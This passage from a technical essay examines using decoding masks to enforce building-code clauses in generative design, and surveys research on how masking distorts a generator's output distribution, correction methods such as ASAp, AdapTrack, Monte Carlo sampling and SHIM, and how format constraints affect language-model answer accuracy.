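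The improvement is smaller than it looks. Judging from the numbers, the system had succeeded on 140 of the 255 discarded sentences, so the classifier removed more successes than failures. It also left 210 failures among the sentences it labeled suitable. A mask built from those translations would have been wrong or incomplete in more than a quarter of its clauses.

Zhang and El-Gohary tested an earlier stage of translation, in which software picks out the subject, quantity and other elements of a sentence. On five sentences of each type, the software's F1 score was 96 to 97% for the three simplest types and 76 to 80% for the three most complex. Translation therefore works best on the clauses that a programmer could most easily code by hand.

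Both systems are older than today's language models, which can write code directly from a clause and probably make fewer mistakes. But a model has to understand a clause before it can translate it, and the models that Qiu and colleagues tested on Hong Kong's fire code got mediocre marks for their written answers. Even a 1% error rate across 749 clauses would put about seven wrong rules into the mask.

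Excessive strictness is harder to notice in a mask than in a checker. If a checker wrongly rejects a finished building, the designer can compare the drawing with the clause and object. A mask that is too strict removes a legal option before anyone sees it, and the generator produces a different legal building. Developers could look for such errors by replaying designs that officials have approved, one step at a time. If the mask blocks a step, either the mask is too strict or the officials granted an exception.

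A mask that is too lenient lets the generator produce illegal buildings. A checker can catch them, but only if it is based on a separate reading of the regulation, because a checker built from the same translation will contain the same mistake.

### Checkable when finished, but not before

The studies assume that the checker has a complete design. On a finished plan, a program can check that no dead-end corridor exceeds the limit of 50 feet. But if the generator draws corridors from one end to the other, every corridor is a dead end until it reaches a junction or an exit. A mask that applied the limit to the unfinished plan would forbid all long corridors. An exact mask lets a corridor continue past 50 feet if it can still reach a junction or an exit, and prevents the generator from ending the corridor before it does.

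Percentage limits cause a similar problem. For very large buildings, the International Building Code limits the hazardous areas along the perimeter to 10% of the building's area, among other conditions. If the generator begins with a hazardous storeroom of 200 m², that room is 100% of the building so far. The design can still become legal if the rest of the building brings the total to at least 2,000 m². If the site has space for only 1,500 m², no design that includes the room can be legal. Unlike checking a finished design, masking therefore requires knowing how large the building can become.

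The following table classifies eight requirements, some simplified, from the International Building Code, ISO 21542, the Chinese codes and the guidance for England and Wales.

*Which clauses a mask can enforce (author's own analysis)*

| Clause | Data needed | Can a mask enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door has a clear width of at least 800 mm | Width of the door | Yes | The mask offers only doors that are wide enough |
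| Stair risers are at least 4 inches high | Riser height and the height still to climb | Yes, by looking ahead | The last riser must not be left with less than 4 inches |
| Hazardous areas along the perimeter are at most 10% of the building's area | Both areas so far and the largest possible building | Yes, if the site and outline come first | Later rooms can bring the percentage down |
| Exits in a cable tunnel are at most 120 m apart, which limits the travel distance to an exit | Position of the last exit | Yes, if the generator works along the tunnel | The mask can require an exit before the gap gets too long |
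| Walls beside an escape court less than 10 feet wide resist fire for one hour | Width of the court and rating of the walls | Yes | Whichever the generator chooses first limits the other |
| Windows that provide a room's daylight have a glazed area of at least 8% of the floor area | Floor area, window area and free outside wall | Yes, with a reserve | The mask must keep enough outside wall for the windows |
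| Escape routes are "of sufficient number and capacity" | An expert's judgement | Only through a substitute | The mask can enforce a number that somebody has chosen |
| An official may approve an alternative that is equivalent to what the code prescribes | The official's decision | Not before the decision | No program can look up a decision that nobody has made |

A program can check each of the first six clauses on a finished design. How easily a mask can enforce them depends on which facts are still missing when the generator makes its choice. For example, fire resistance often depends on a building's use, and a mask can enforce such a rule easily if the generator sets the use before it chooses the walls. The tunnel rule is easy to enforce because a tunnel has only one direction. On a floor plan with many possible routes, the order in which the generator places exits and walls matters much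 more.

The daylight rule in the table is manageable because the code expresses it as a ratio of areas. A rule about the light that reaches a desk would need a simulation, which the mask might have to run for every window the generator could choose. Balconies and neighbouring wings added later could also darken a room that had already passed.

One sentence can contain both kinds of requirement. The clause that sets the door width of 800 mm also requires the door to be "easy to open and close". A mask can enforce the width directly. For the second requirement, Hjelseth suggests a list of products that some organisation has approved. A mask can easily enforce the list, but the organisation has to decide what counts as easy to open and close.

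The counts for the Chinese fire code give a rough estimate of how many clauses fall on each side. Of its 1,004 sentences, 280 (28%) restrict properties that the model records directly. A mask can probably enforce most of these, like the door width, at the step where the generator chooses the property. Another 193 (19%) require a calculation, and for many of them the mask will need a suitable order of steps or a reserve. These shares treat each clause separately, so they don't show whether all the masks could work together.

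### Open texture and official exceptions

Some clauses cannot be masked even with better software, because they raise questions that have no settled answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which is that general words have both clear and doubtful cases. He called this open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park certainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to an electric toy car.

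Hart argued that lawmakers can't remove such doubts in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. If a toy car appears in the park, somebody has to weigh the children's enjoyment against other people's peace and quiet, which is a new decision even if it looks like an application of the old rule.

Words such as "adequate" and "sufficient" leave this decision to an official, but open texture also affects clauses that look precise. The guidance for England and Wales calls for a smoke alarm on every storey. A house with a sleeping platform above the living room might count as having one storey or two, and whoever writes the mask has to decide which. Malsane also found that the section on alarms uses terms such as "smoke alarms", "detectors" and "alarm units" for the same general idea, without making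 clear how they differ.

A mask that relies on labels can also allow the danger a rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the mask forbids a 60-foot dead-end corridor but has no rule for lobbies. The generator could label a space of the same shape a lobby, and the mask would allow it. A human inspector would probably notice that people can get trapped there. The programmer can add a definition based on shape, but it may not cover a new shape.

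A separate language model could judge the doubtful clauses at each step, so the generator still would not need to know the rule. But the mask would then be only as reliable as that model's judgments, and it would no longer guarantee that the design obeys the law. The model would also have to judge unfinished designs, and even an expert may not be able to say clearly whether an unfinished design complies.

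Solihin and Eastman cite a study which confirmed that people interpret building rules inconsistently, and add that an officer's reading often reflects experience and locality. An officer who reads a rule differently from the way the mask encodes it may therefore still reject a design that the mask allows.

Exceptions are a different problem, because an official who fully understands a clause may still allow a departure from it. Under the International Building Code, an official can approve an alternative material or method that serves the code's intent and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. The guidance for England and Wales describes practical ways to meet broader legal requirements, so a design can depart from the guidance and still be legal.

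An official can normally approve an alternative only after somebody has proposed it, and a mask based on the written clauses prevents the generator from proposing it. Generate-and-test has an advantage here because, when the checker fails an unusual design, the operators can still send it to the official with an argument for its safety. With a mask, they would have to suspend the clause in advance and flag every resulting design for review.

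Once an official has approved an alternative for a project, the operators can add it to that project's mask. Adding it for all buildings would go further than the official did, because the approval may have depended on that project's circumstances. For example, a timber staircase might be acceptable in one building because the building has sprinklers and a second way out, which another building may lack.

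## How masking changes what the generator produces, and methods that correct it

Even an error-free mask changes how often the generator produces each legal design relative to the others. Generate-and-test keeps these proportions. If the generator draws one legal layout twice as often as another, it will still be twice as common after a checker discards the illegal ones. A mask can change the proportions so much that a layout that is rare among the generator's legal designs becomes the most common one. Researchers have developed several corrections, which differ in how much computation they need and what information about the rule they require.

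### Rescaling once or at every step

Let P(x) be the probability that the generator, working without a mask, produces the complete design x. If a checker keeps only the legal designs, the result is the conditional distribution,

conditional(x) = P(x) / Z for a legal design x, and 0 for an illegal one,

where Z is the total probability of all legal designs, or the unmasked validity rate.

A mask rescales at every step instead of once at the end. Let s₁, s₂, …, s_T be the total probability that the generator places on the allowed options at each step on the way to x. At the restaurant door, this total was 0.40. The mask divides each step's probability by the total for that step, so for a legal design

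masked(x) = P(x) / (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T).

Dividing the second formula by the first gives the error:

masked(x) / conditional(x) = Z / (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T).

Z is the same for every design, but the product below it varies. Masking therefore produces too many designs that needed heavy blocking and too few that the generator would have completed legally by itself.

The same comparison works for a single step. Write h for future validity, the probability that the unmasked generator would finish legally from a given prefix. Alpay and Senturk use Bayes' rule to show that

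conditional(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix),

where p(v | prefix) is the generator's own probability for the next step v. The masked distribution is p(v | prefix) / s. The mask has checked that h(prefix + v) is above zero and then dropped it from the formula, so a step that almost always leads to a legal design gets no advantage over one that almost never does.

### A layout that is easy to choose and hard to finish

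Suppose a restaurant must have two exits, but the generator doesn't know this. It first chooses between two layouts. Layout A has the kitchen across the whole back of the building, which leaves little room for a second exit, and layout B leaves plenty.

| Layout | Generator's probability | Future validity | Product | Conditional distribution | Masked distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
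| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

With generate-and-test, 0.9% of all attempts are legal designs with layout A and 9% are legal designs with layout B. Layout A therefore makes up 0.9 / 9.9 of the legal designs, or about one in eleven.

The mask allows both layouts because each can still lead to a legal design, so the odds of the first choice stay at 90 to 10. After layout A, the mask blocks every step that would rule out a second exit, which forces the generator to draw one of the designs it would otherwise reach once in a hundred attempts. As a result, nine out of ten restaurants have the awkward layout, with an exit squeezed in wherever it still fits.

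The error occurs because the generator doesn't account for the rule. If it accounted for the second exit, it would either choose layout A less often or plan for the exit after choosing it. If it never broke the rule, every future validity would be 1 and the two distributions would be identical. The mask can't correct the error because it only checks whether a legal ending exists, and the generator had already chosen a layout before the mask blocked any step.

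The generator's ignorance of a rule causes this error only when the rule is harder to satisfy after some choices than after others. Alpay and Senturk prove that the masked and conditional probabilities for the next step are equal if and only if every allowed option is equally likely to lead to a valid output. For example, if the generator picks an approved insulation material 40% of the time whatever the layout, a mask on insulation leaves the proportions between layouts unchanged.

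Alpay and Senturk also bound the error at one step. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The divergence of the masked step from the conditional one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest future validity to the lowest. For the two layouts, the bound is ln 90, or 4.5, and the actual divergence is 1.84.

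### The distortion in real language models

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A language model has to call the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a software library. The library's developers had renamed this function from "matrix_rank" to "linalg.matrix_rank", and the mask allowed only names in the current version. Without the mask, the model gave the old name a probability of 57%, the new one 19%, and "matrix_power", which computes something else, 0.2%.

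Under the mask, "matrix_power" became the most likely answer, at 58%. The model usually began with "matrix", which the mask allowed because several valid names start that way. It then put 99.6% of its probability on "rank", which the mask blocked, and most of the remaining 0.4% on "power". The new name stayed at 20%, although without the mask it was almost a hundred times as likely as "matrix_power".

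The distortion from masking can be nearly total. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measure this distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.81 for the two restaurant layouts. When they asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for strings of correctly paired brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.996.

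That result also shows why the conditional distribution isn't always better. In a second run of the bracket test, the model almost never wrote correct brackets without help, and nearly all of its few legal outputs were empty strings. The conditional distribution was therefore almost entirely on the empty string, so a perfect correction would have returned it almost every time.

The exit door raises the same problem. Suppose the brief leaves the size open, and the generator produces 80 seats or 30 seats with equal probability. At 80 seats, only 40% of its probability is on legal doors. At 30 seats, the door is allowed to open inwards, so the figure is 90%. Under the conditional distribution, the larger restaurant has a probability of 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%, while masking keeps it at 50% and changes the door. A client would probably prefer the masked result, since turning a door round costs little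 and losing 50 seats costs a lot. Correction matters more when the forced repair spoils the design, as with layout A.

### Rejecting finished designs

Generate-and-test samples the conditional distribution exactly, and the proof is short. The first attempt produces a particular legal design x with probability P(x). The second attempt is the one that produces it if the first attempt failed, which has probability (1 − Z) × P(x), and so on. The total is

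P(x) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = P(x) / Z,

which is the conditional probability of x. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't bias the result. It only means that the procedure sometimes returns nothing.

When Z is small, this method takes many attempts. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for SQLite, a database program, and only 2 of 500 obeyed their grammar. The other corrections are meant to reach the same distribution while discarding less output.

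### Keeping a record of blocked probability

Park and colleagues, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), gave the problem the name that later papers use and proposed a correction called ASAp. As Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues describe it, ASAp starts with an estimated future validity of 1 for every prefix. It then produces outputs under the mask and records how much of the generator's probability the mask blocked after each prefix. It lowers these estimates accordingly and uses them to adjust the choices in the next output.

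Suppose, in the restaurant example, that all the blocking happens at the step after the choice of layout. The first design has layout A with probability 0.9, as under a plain mask. If the generator chooses A, 99% of the probability at the next step is blocked, so ASAp lowers its estimate of the share allowed after A to 0.01. The probability of A in the next design is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or 8%. Once ASAp has also tried layout B, the probability of A becomes the correct 9%.

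A real design has far more than two branches, so ASAp learns slowly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that it can take thousands of outputs to start converging. On the SQLite scripts, 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than outputs from a plain mask. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) also allowed ASAp 100 outputs on each of 14 grammars for short formulas about bit vectors (fixed-length rows of binary digits), and it did worse than the mask on 11 of them. On their full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. Both groups were comparing ASAp with their own methods, but they agree that it learns slowly.

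AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps a similar record but uses it to repair the output in progress. Whenever the mask blocks some probability, the program recalculates how likely each earlier choice should have been. It keeps the choice with probability

(new probability of the choice) / (old probability of the choice),

and otherwise goes back and makes a different one. In the PyTorch example, the blocked "rank" lowers the proper probability of starting with "matrix" from 60% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time, and usually returns to the beginning and tries a name such as "linalg.matrix_rank".

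In the restaurant example, after discovering how much the mask blocks, AdapTrack would keep layout A about 9% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that the proportions are correct among the outputs a run has explored. With only two layouts, the probabilities of all the routes through the algorithm that end in layout A add up to exactly one in eleven, so even the first design has the right distribution.

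Li and colleagues' main experiment approximates the case where a generator doesn't know which rule applies. They took 419 functions from TensorFlow, another software library, whose names gained a longer prefix in the second version. The prompt didn't reveal which version the program used, and only the mask had the list of valid names. Four models of about 7 billion parameters had to complete a call to the right function, taking the most likely option at each step. With the second version's names, they were right in 2 to 12% of cases without a mask, 10 to 21% with one, and 45 to 61% with AdapTrack. The right function was often the models' best valid option, but the plain mask had prevented them from reaching it.

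The advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. On 1,000 real program files that used these functions, accuracy rose from 30–36% under a mask to 41–49% with AdapTrack. On two general programming tests, where the mask enforced correct types, the gain on the first attempt was 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also compared distributions directly, using 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems and 100 for a 37th. Most of the problems came from Park and colleagues' tests, which ask for short formulas or for sentences bracketed by their grammatical structure. Averaged over the problems, the divergence from the generator's unrestricted distribution was 11.46 for the mask, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. Measuring against that distribution adds an unknown constant for each problem, so only the differences between methods are meaningful. On the bit-vector problems, AdapTrack was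 hardly better than the mask.

On the TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking did with the old names and about 60% more often with the new ones. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit. But function names are short, and a floor plan generator might need to go back to a layout it chose hundreds of steps earlier.

### Comparing several designs

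Sequential Monte Carlo builds many partial designs at once. Özgü and colleagues trace its use for this problem to Lew and colleagues' *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models Using Probabilistic Programs* (2023). In the standard form, each partial design has a weight, which the program multiplies at each step by s, the share of probability that the mask left in place. From time to time, the program drops designs with low weights and copies those with high ones.

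If the program starts 1,000 restaurant designs, about 900 have layout A and 100 have layout B. After blocking, each A has a weight of 0.01 and each B a weight of 0.90, so the totals are in the correct proportion, 9 to 90. The result is only approximate when there are few designs. With five, there is a 59% chance that all start with layout A, and copying cannot bring back a layout that none of them has. The computation grows in proportion to the number of designs.

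Markov chain Monte Carlo revises one complete design repeatedly. The version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues works as follows:

1. Produce a complete design under the mask.
2. Choose a point in the design, keep everything before it, and regenerate the rest under the mask.
3. Accept the new design or keep the old one, according to a probability that favours designs which the mask had produced too rarely.
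4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last design.

The simplest variant always regenerates the whole design. The probability of accepting the new one is then

min(1, (s′₁ × s′₂ × …) / (s₁ × s₂ × …)),

where the numbers with a prime belong to the new design and the others to the old one. The unknown Z cancels out, so the program never has to estimate it. A restaurant with layout B always replaces one with layout A, while the reverse happens only once in 90 proposals.

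Every design in the sequence is legal, and the distribution steadily approaches the conditional one with more revisions. But progress may be slow, because the mask proposes layout B only 10% of the time. After ten revisions, the probability that a restaurant has layout A is still 34%, and it takes about 40 revisions to bring it below 10%.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that, on Park and colleagues' problems, ten revisions that each started from scratch reduced the measured divergence by an average factor of 5.1 compared with masking. Revisions that started from a point within the output reduced it by factors of 2.1 to 2.4. These factors are only a rough guide because the measurements include the same kind of unknown constant as those for AdapTrack.

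Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the corrected outputs were more useful for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by mutating example inputs to reach as much of a program's code as possible. Starting from 100 SQLite scripts generated with a plain mask, an hour of fuzzing reached 28.3% of the branches in the code. Scripts from ASAp raised this to 29.9%, and scripts from the best Markov chain variant raised it to 33.7%. Among the three Markov chain variants, though, those closer to the conditional distribution reached slightly fewer branches.

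Revising an output ten times can require generating up to ten more complete outputs for each one returned. In a trial by Özgü and colleagues, a Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long per legal output as their correction, which predicts future validity.

### Predicting future validity

Given the future validity of every allowed step, a program could multiply the generator's probabilities by these values, rescale, and sample directly from the conditional distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that computing the values exactly is much harder than computing the mask. The mask depends only on whether at least one legal ending exists, while future validity is the total probability of all legal endings. For context-free grammars in general, computing future validity is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. This holds even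 if the generator chooses each token independently of the others.

Some rules with running totals are an exception. In one test, Nie and colleagues used strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, much like a budget that allows 15 expensive fittings among 30. The generator writes a one with probability 0.7 at every step. A plain mask lets it use up the ones early and then forces a run of zeros, and the resulting distribution is at a distance of 0.91 from the conditional distribution. There are 614 million legal strings, but the program needs only 496 states to record the position and the number of ones so far. It computed the future validity of every state in about a millisecond. The correction lowers the probability of starting with a one from 0.7 to 0.48.

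The small table is enough because this generator's choices don't depend on what it has already written. A language model uses the earlier text, so two prefixes with the same number of ones can have different future validities. Nie and colleagues obtained exact values for Qwen3-8B by listing every legal output in data formats that allow up to 2,000 of them. Using these values completely removed distances of 0.17 to 0.68. This method wouldn't work for buildings because there are too many legal ones to list.

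The alternative is to estimate. Nie and colleagues compared several estimators on the bracket strings, this time with a toy language model for which they could compute the right answer.

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from the conditional distribution | Extra model calls per position |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain mask) | 0.418 | 0 |
| Probability of a legal next step, from scores already computed | 0.359 | 0 |
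| Four trial endings for each option | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight trial endings for each option | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0 |

The exact calculation would give zero with unlimited samples. Looking one step ahead adds almost no computation, but it made the distribution worse on three of four small data formats, in which a single choice changed everything that could follow. Trial endings work much better but require far too much computation for ordinary use. Also, if only 1% of layout A's endings are legal, eight trials will find no legal ending 92% of the time, and the program will wrongly exclude the layout.

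Estimates also need to be more accurate for rules that the generator seldom obeys. Nie and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than δ, and the allowed steps have an average future validity of *m*, the distance at that step is at most δ / (*m* − δ), as long as δ is smaller than *m*. For the two layouts, *m* is 0.099, so if no error exceeds 0.01, the distance is at most about 0.11. If *m* were 0.001, the same bound would require estimates accurate to 0.0001.

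Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns the estimates beforehand. The program that computes a grammar mask already tracks the output's structure, such as which brackets are open and which words could complete the current fragment. SHIM draws 1,000 outputs from the unmasked generator and labels each step by whether the finished output was legal. It then trains a small model to predict the label from the mask program's records and the proposed token. During generation, it multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. It never restores a forbidden token, so the output is still guaranteed to be legal.

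With Mistral-7B, the simpler version of SHIM, a logistic regression, came closer to the conditional distribution than the mask did on 12 of the 14 bit-vector grammars. The average divergence fell from about 0.16 to 0.04. An output took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for the mask and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM was probably faster than the mask because it avoided choices that lead to long, forced endings. The results were less consistent on four database queries. On the only one that combined two tables, the logistic regression raised the divergence from 0.25 to 0.38.

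SHIM works only if the unmasked generator sometimes produces legal outputs. At the rate that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found for SQLite scripts, 1,000 outputs would include about four legal examples. If a generator drew a building that met the fire code once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no legal buildings, and the small model would have nothing to learn from. A developer could train the small model on one clause of the code at a time, since a single clause is easier to satisfy by chance, but the separate predictions might not combine correctly.

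### Where the corrections keep what they learn

None of these methods changes the generator's weights. They all use more information than a mask does, because whether a partial output will end up valid depends on both the rule and what the generator tends to produce. Each method gets this information in a different way.

| Method | What it must find out | Where it keeps the information |
|---|---|---|
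| Generate-and-test | Whether each finished design is legal | In the checker |
| ASAp | How much probability the mask blocks after each prefix | In a table that grows with every output |
| AdapTrack | The same | In a table for the current output, which later outputs can reuse |
| Sequential and Markov chain Monte Carlo | How much probability the mask blocks on the way to each design | In temporary weights or acceptance probabilities |
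| Exact future validity | The probability of every legal ending | In a table computed in advance |
| SHIM | Which of 1,000 sample outputs are legal | In a small model beside the generator |

The tables and the small model contain rule knowledge in a usable form. If the generator is not to learn the rules, its training data and prompt must exclude both of them, as well as the text of the regulation. The generator still sees the partial design, which the correction has influenced. AdapTrack at least removes an abandoned branch before the generator continues, so the generator sees no record of the failed attempt.

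The stored estimates also make a rule harder to replace. When a regulation changes, plain masking and both Monte Carlo methods need only a new mask. SHIM must also label new sample outputs and train its small model for up to five minutes, and ASAp must start again with an empty table. Changing the generator also makes the old estimates obsolete.

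## Experiments on answer quality under a mask

A mask can distort the generator's distribution without making its outputs worse, so researchers have tested for damage using problems with known answers. In most of these experiments, a language model solves a problem and returns the answer in a format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. The results seem to conflict, since accuracy fell sharply in some studies, fell slightly in others and rose in one. They differ mainly because switching to JSON can change the prompt, the room the model has to work through the problem, and the tokens it may choose, all at once.

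### The dispute over structured answers

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues compared language models reasoning in ordinary prose with models reasoning inside JSON. They reported lower accuracy with JSON, with notable losses on school mathematics, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking partners or objects that people swap. dottxt, a company that develops masking software, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison was unfair.

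*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later identified mistakes in Tam and colleagues' prompts. Two versions of the swapping task listed seven possible answers but told the model to choose one of four. Some of the worked examples belonged to a different task, including one that gave "race" as the response to a sentence about a boring Norwegian man. These mistakes make it hard to separate the format's effect from the prompt's, though they don't show that the format was harmless.

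Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers extract the answers. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of reading Llama 3 8B's answers to the swapping task. A program that searched for a fixed phrase such as "answer is" found the right answer in 1% of cases. A larger language model that read the whole text found it in 27%. When a mask made Llama add a final answer in JSON, that answer was right in 39% of cases. They attribute the differences entirely to the extraction method, since the reasoning was the same each time.

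### The cost of asking for a format

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the prompt from the mask. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text and in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), with the mask off and on. The total loss then has two parts:

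total loss = (free text − format requested) + (format requested − format requested and masked).

Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The request lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and the mask by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it without the mask.

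Some effects were larger than these averages. On mathematics in JSON, the mask nearly doubled the loss for three of the six models. The smallest, SmolLM3-3B, lost 12 points from the request alone and 23 with the mask.

Asking for a format probably causes much of the drop in accuracy by changing how long the model reasons. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the format changed the output's length the most, in either direction.

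By contrast, requesting a format in the prompt raised average accuracy by 1 to 3 points for three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Masks for JSON did no harm on average. Since the companies don't publish their training methods, Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the models were trained on structured output or became robust in some other way.

GPT-5.4 nano did fail badly with masks for other formats. On mathematics, its accuracy fell from 89% in free text to about 30% under an XML mask. Requesting XML in the prompt without a mask lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Under the mask, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as a promise to use algebra, and did not calculate the answer. Its predecessor scored 87% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI had trained the newer model to work with JSON masks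 and that the skill did not carry over to other formats.

### Room to reason

A mask that allows only an answer prevents the model from writing out its working first. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied this in small models, which have little spare capacity, by giving 1,000 short problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models were prompted for JSON without a mask, 61.5% of the outputs had the required form and 19.7% contained the right answer. Under a mask that required a JSON object containing only the answer, practically all outputs had the required form, but only 11.0% were right.

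Wrong answers in valid form rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs. Software can reject a malformed output, so somebody notices the failure, but the software will act on a wrong answer in valid form. Similarly, a mask could turn a design that an inspector would have refused into a legal building that works badly.

The loss of accuracy depends on what counts as a right answer. The 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed JSON. If a correct answer counts only when software could use the output, accuracy was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under the mask because its unmasked JSON was so poor.

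Ray also ran a smaller test that varied how much the models could reason before answering. Four models averaged 26.8% when the mask allowed only an answer, and 36.5% when it also allowed a field for reasoning before the answer. They averaged 40.7% when they solved the problem first and put the answer into JSON afterwards.

*Thinking Before Constraining* applies this idea by letting the model reason without a mask until it produces the token that normally ends its output. The system then switches the mask on instead of stopping, and the model writes its final answer in JSON. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with this method and 48.9% when the mask covered the reasoning too. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap was much smaller, 86.9% against 84.2%, and its two scores on the swapping task were equal.

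Answer quality depends on when the mask switches on. In one version, an opening curly bracket also switched it on. Models sometimes write one mid-calculation, and the mask then cut their reasoning short. Nguyen and colleagues report that this version did more than 30% worse on school mathematics than the one that switched the mask on only at the end of the reasoning.

CRANE, an earlier method (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), lets the model reason freely but applies a mask whenever it writes an expression between special quotation marks. Nguyen and colleagues report improvements of up to 32% over CRANE on mathematics problems with symbols in place of numbers. They attribute the gap to CRANE's grammar, which lacked operations that some solutions needed, such as rounding. The comparison is not quite even, because they added an instruction to the prompt, graded their own method's answers by hand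 and reused published figures for the earlier methods.

Lee and colleagues tested two other ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answered in free text and then reformatted its answer in a second call, which raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted answer. In the second, the model used a private scratchpad before giving the formatted answer, which raised accuracy by 9.2 points but made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse.

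These remedies work because a format concerns only how the answer looks, but a fire code restricts the design itself. A generator that planned a restaurant without the mask could still choose a layout with little room for a second exit. The mask would then force it to abandon a plan that all its earlier reasoning supported.

### The mask by itself

An experiment has to hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed to isolate the effect of the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, under these conditions, a mask that allows the correct answer can't reduce accuracy. Masking divides an allowed answer's original probability by the share of probability that the mask allows at each step. None of these shares exceeds 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely, and it becomes more likely if the mask blocks any probability along the way.

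The proof compares masking with everything the unmasked generator produces, including its illegal outputs, but does not compare it with generate-and-test. Suppose only the roomier of the two restaurant layouts counts as good. Masking raises that layout's share of attempts from 9% to 10%, which satisfies the theorem, but generate-and-test would raise it to 91%.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a format constraint, which fixes only the form of the answer, from a validity constraint, which also rules out impossible answers. When the task is to join the last letters of four names, the validity constraint allows only four-letter answers. They let six Qwen models reason freely, then had a larger model extract the answer from the same reasoning with and without both constraints. The mask raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points when the answer was plain text and by 1 to 3 points when it was JSON.

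Much of the benefit came from the validity constraint, which gives the system a fact about the right answer. Constraints on the reasoning were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

These gains are compatible with the losses that Lee and colleagues measured. Their mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so it could change how the model solved the problem. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so a mask has more failures to repair.

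One of Ray's results is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had the required form with or without a mask, but 91.5% were correct from the prompt alone and only 48.0% were correct under the mask. In 102 of the 104 failures under the mask, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

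A mask that allowed every valid entry should not have caused this. The model's unmasked entries were all valid, so such a mask would have blocked almost nothing, and by the proof it could not have made correct entries less likely. Either the mask was stricter than the validity check, for example by fixing the spacing or the order of the fields, or something else differed between the two runs. Ray does not identify the cause, but reports that SmolLM2's accuracy under another schema changed with the software that ran the model.

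### When the mask and the rule differ

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, study what happens when a mask does not match the rule it is meant to enforce. They describe the situation with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- the model language M, which contains the programs that the model writes with more than a negligible probability;
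- the target language T, which contains the programs that are valid and therefore wanted;
- the constrained language C, which contains the programs that the mask allows.

If the mask is sound, C lies inside T, but the mask can be too strict; if it is complete, T lies inside C, but the mask can be too loose. Whether this does any harm depends on what the model tends to write.

| What the model writes | Example from programming | Example from building design | Result |
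|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, but the mask blocks it | A function used before its definition | A layout that fills both floors exactly, under a conservative mask | The model has to produce something less natural to it |
| Invalid, but the mask allows it | A settings file that defines the same name twice | A dead-end corridor that the generator labels a lobby | The output breaks the rule |
| Invalid, and the mask blocks it | A missing bracket | An exit door that opens inwards | The mask does its job |

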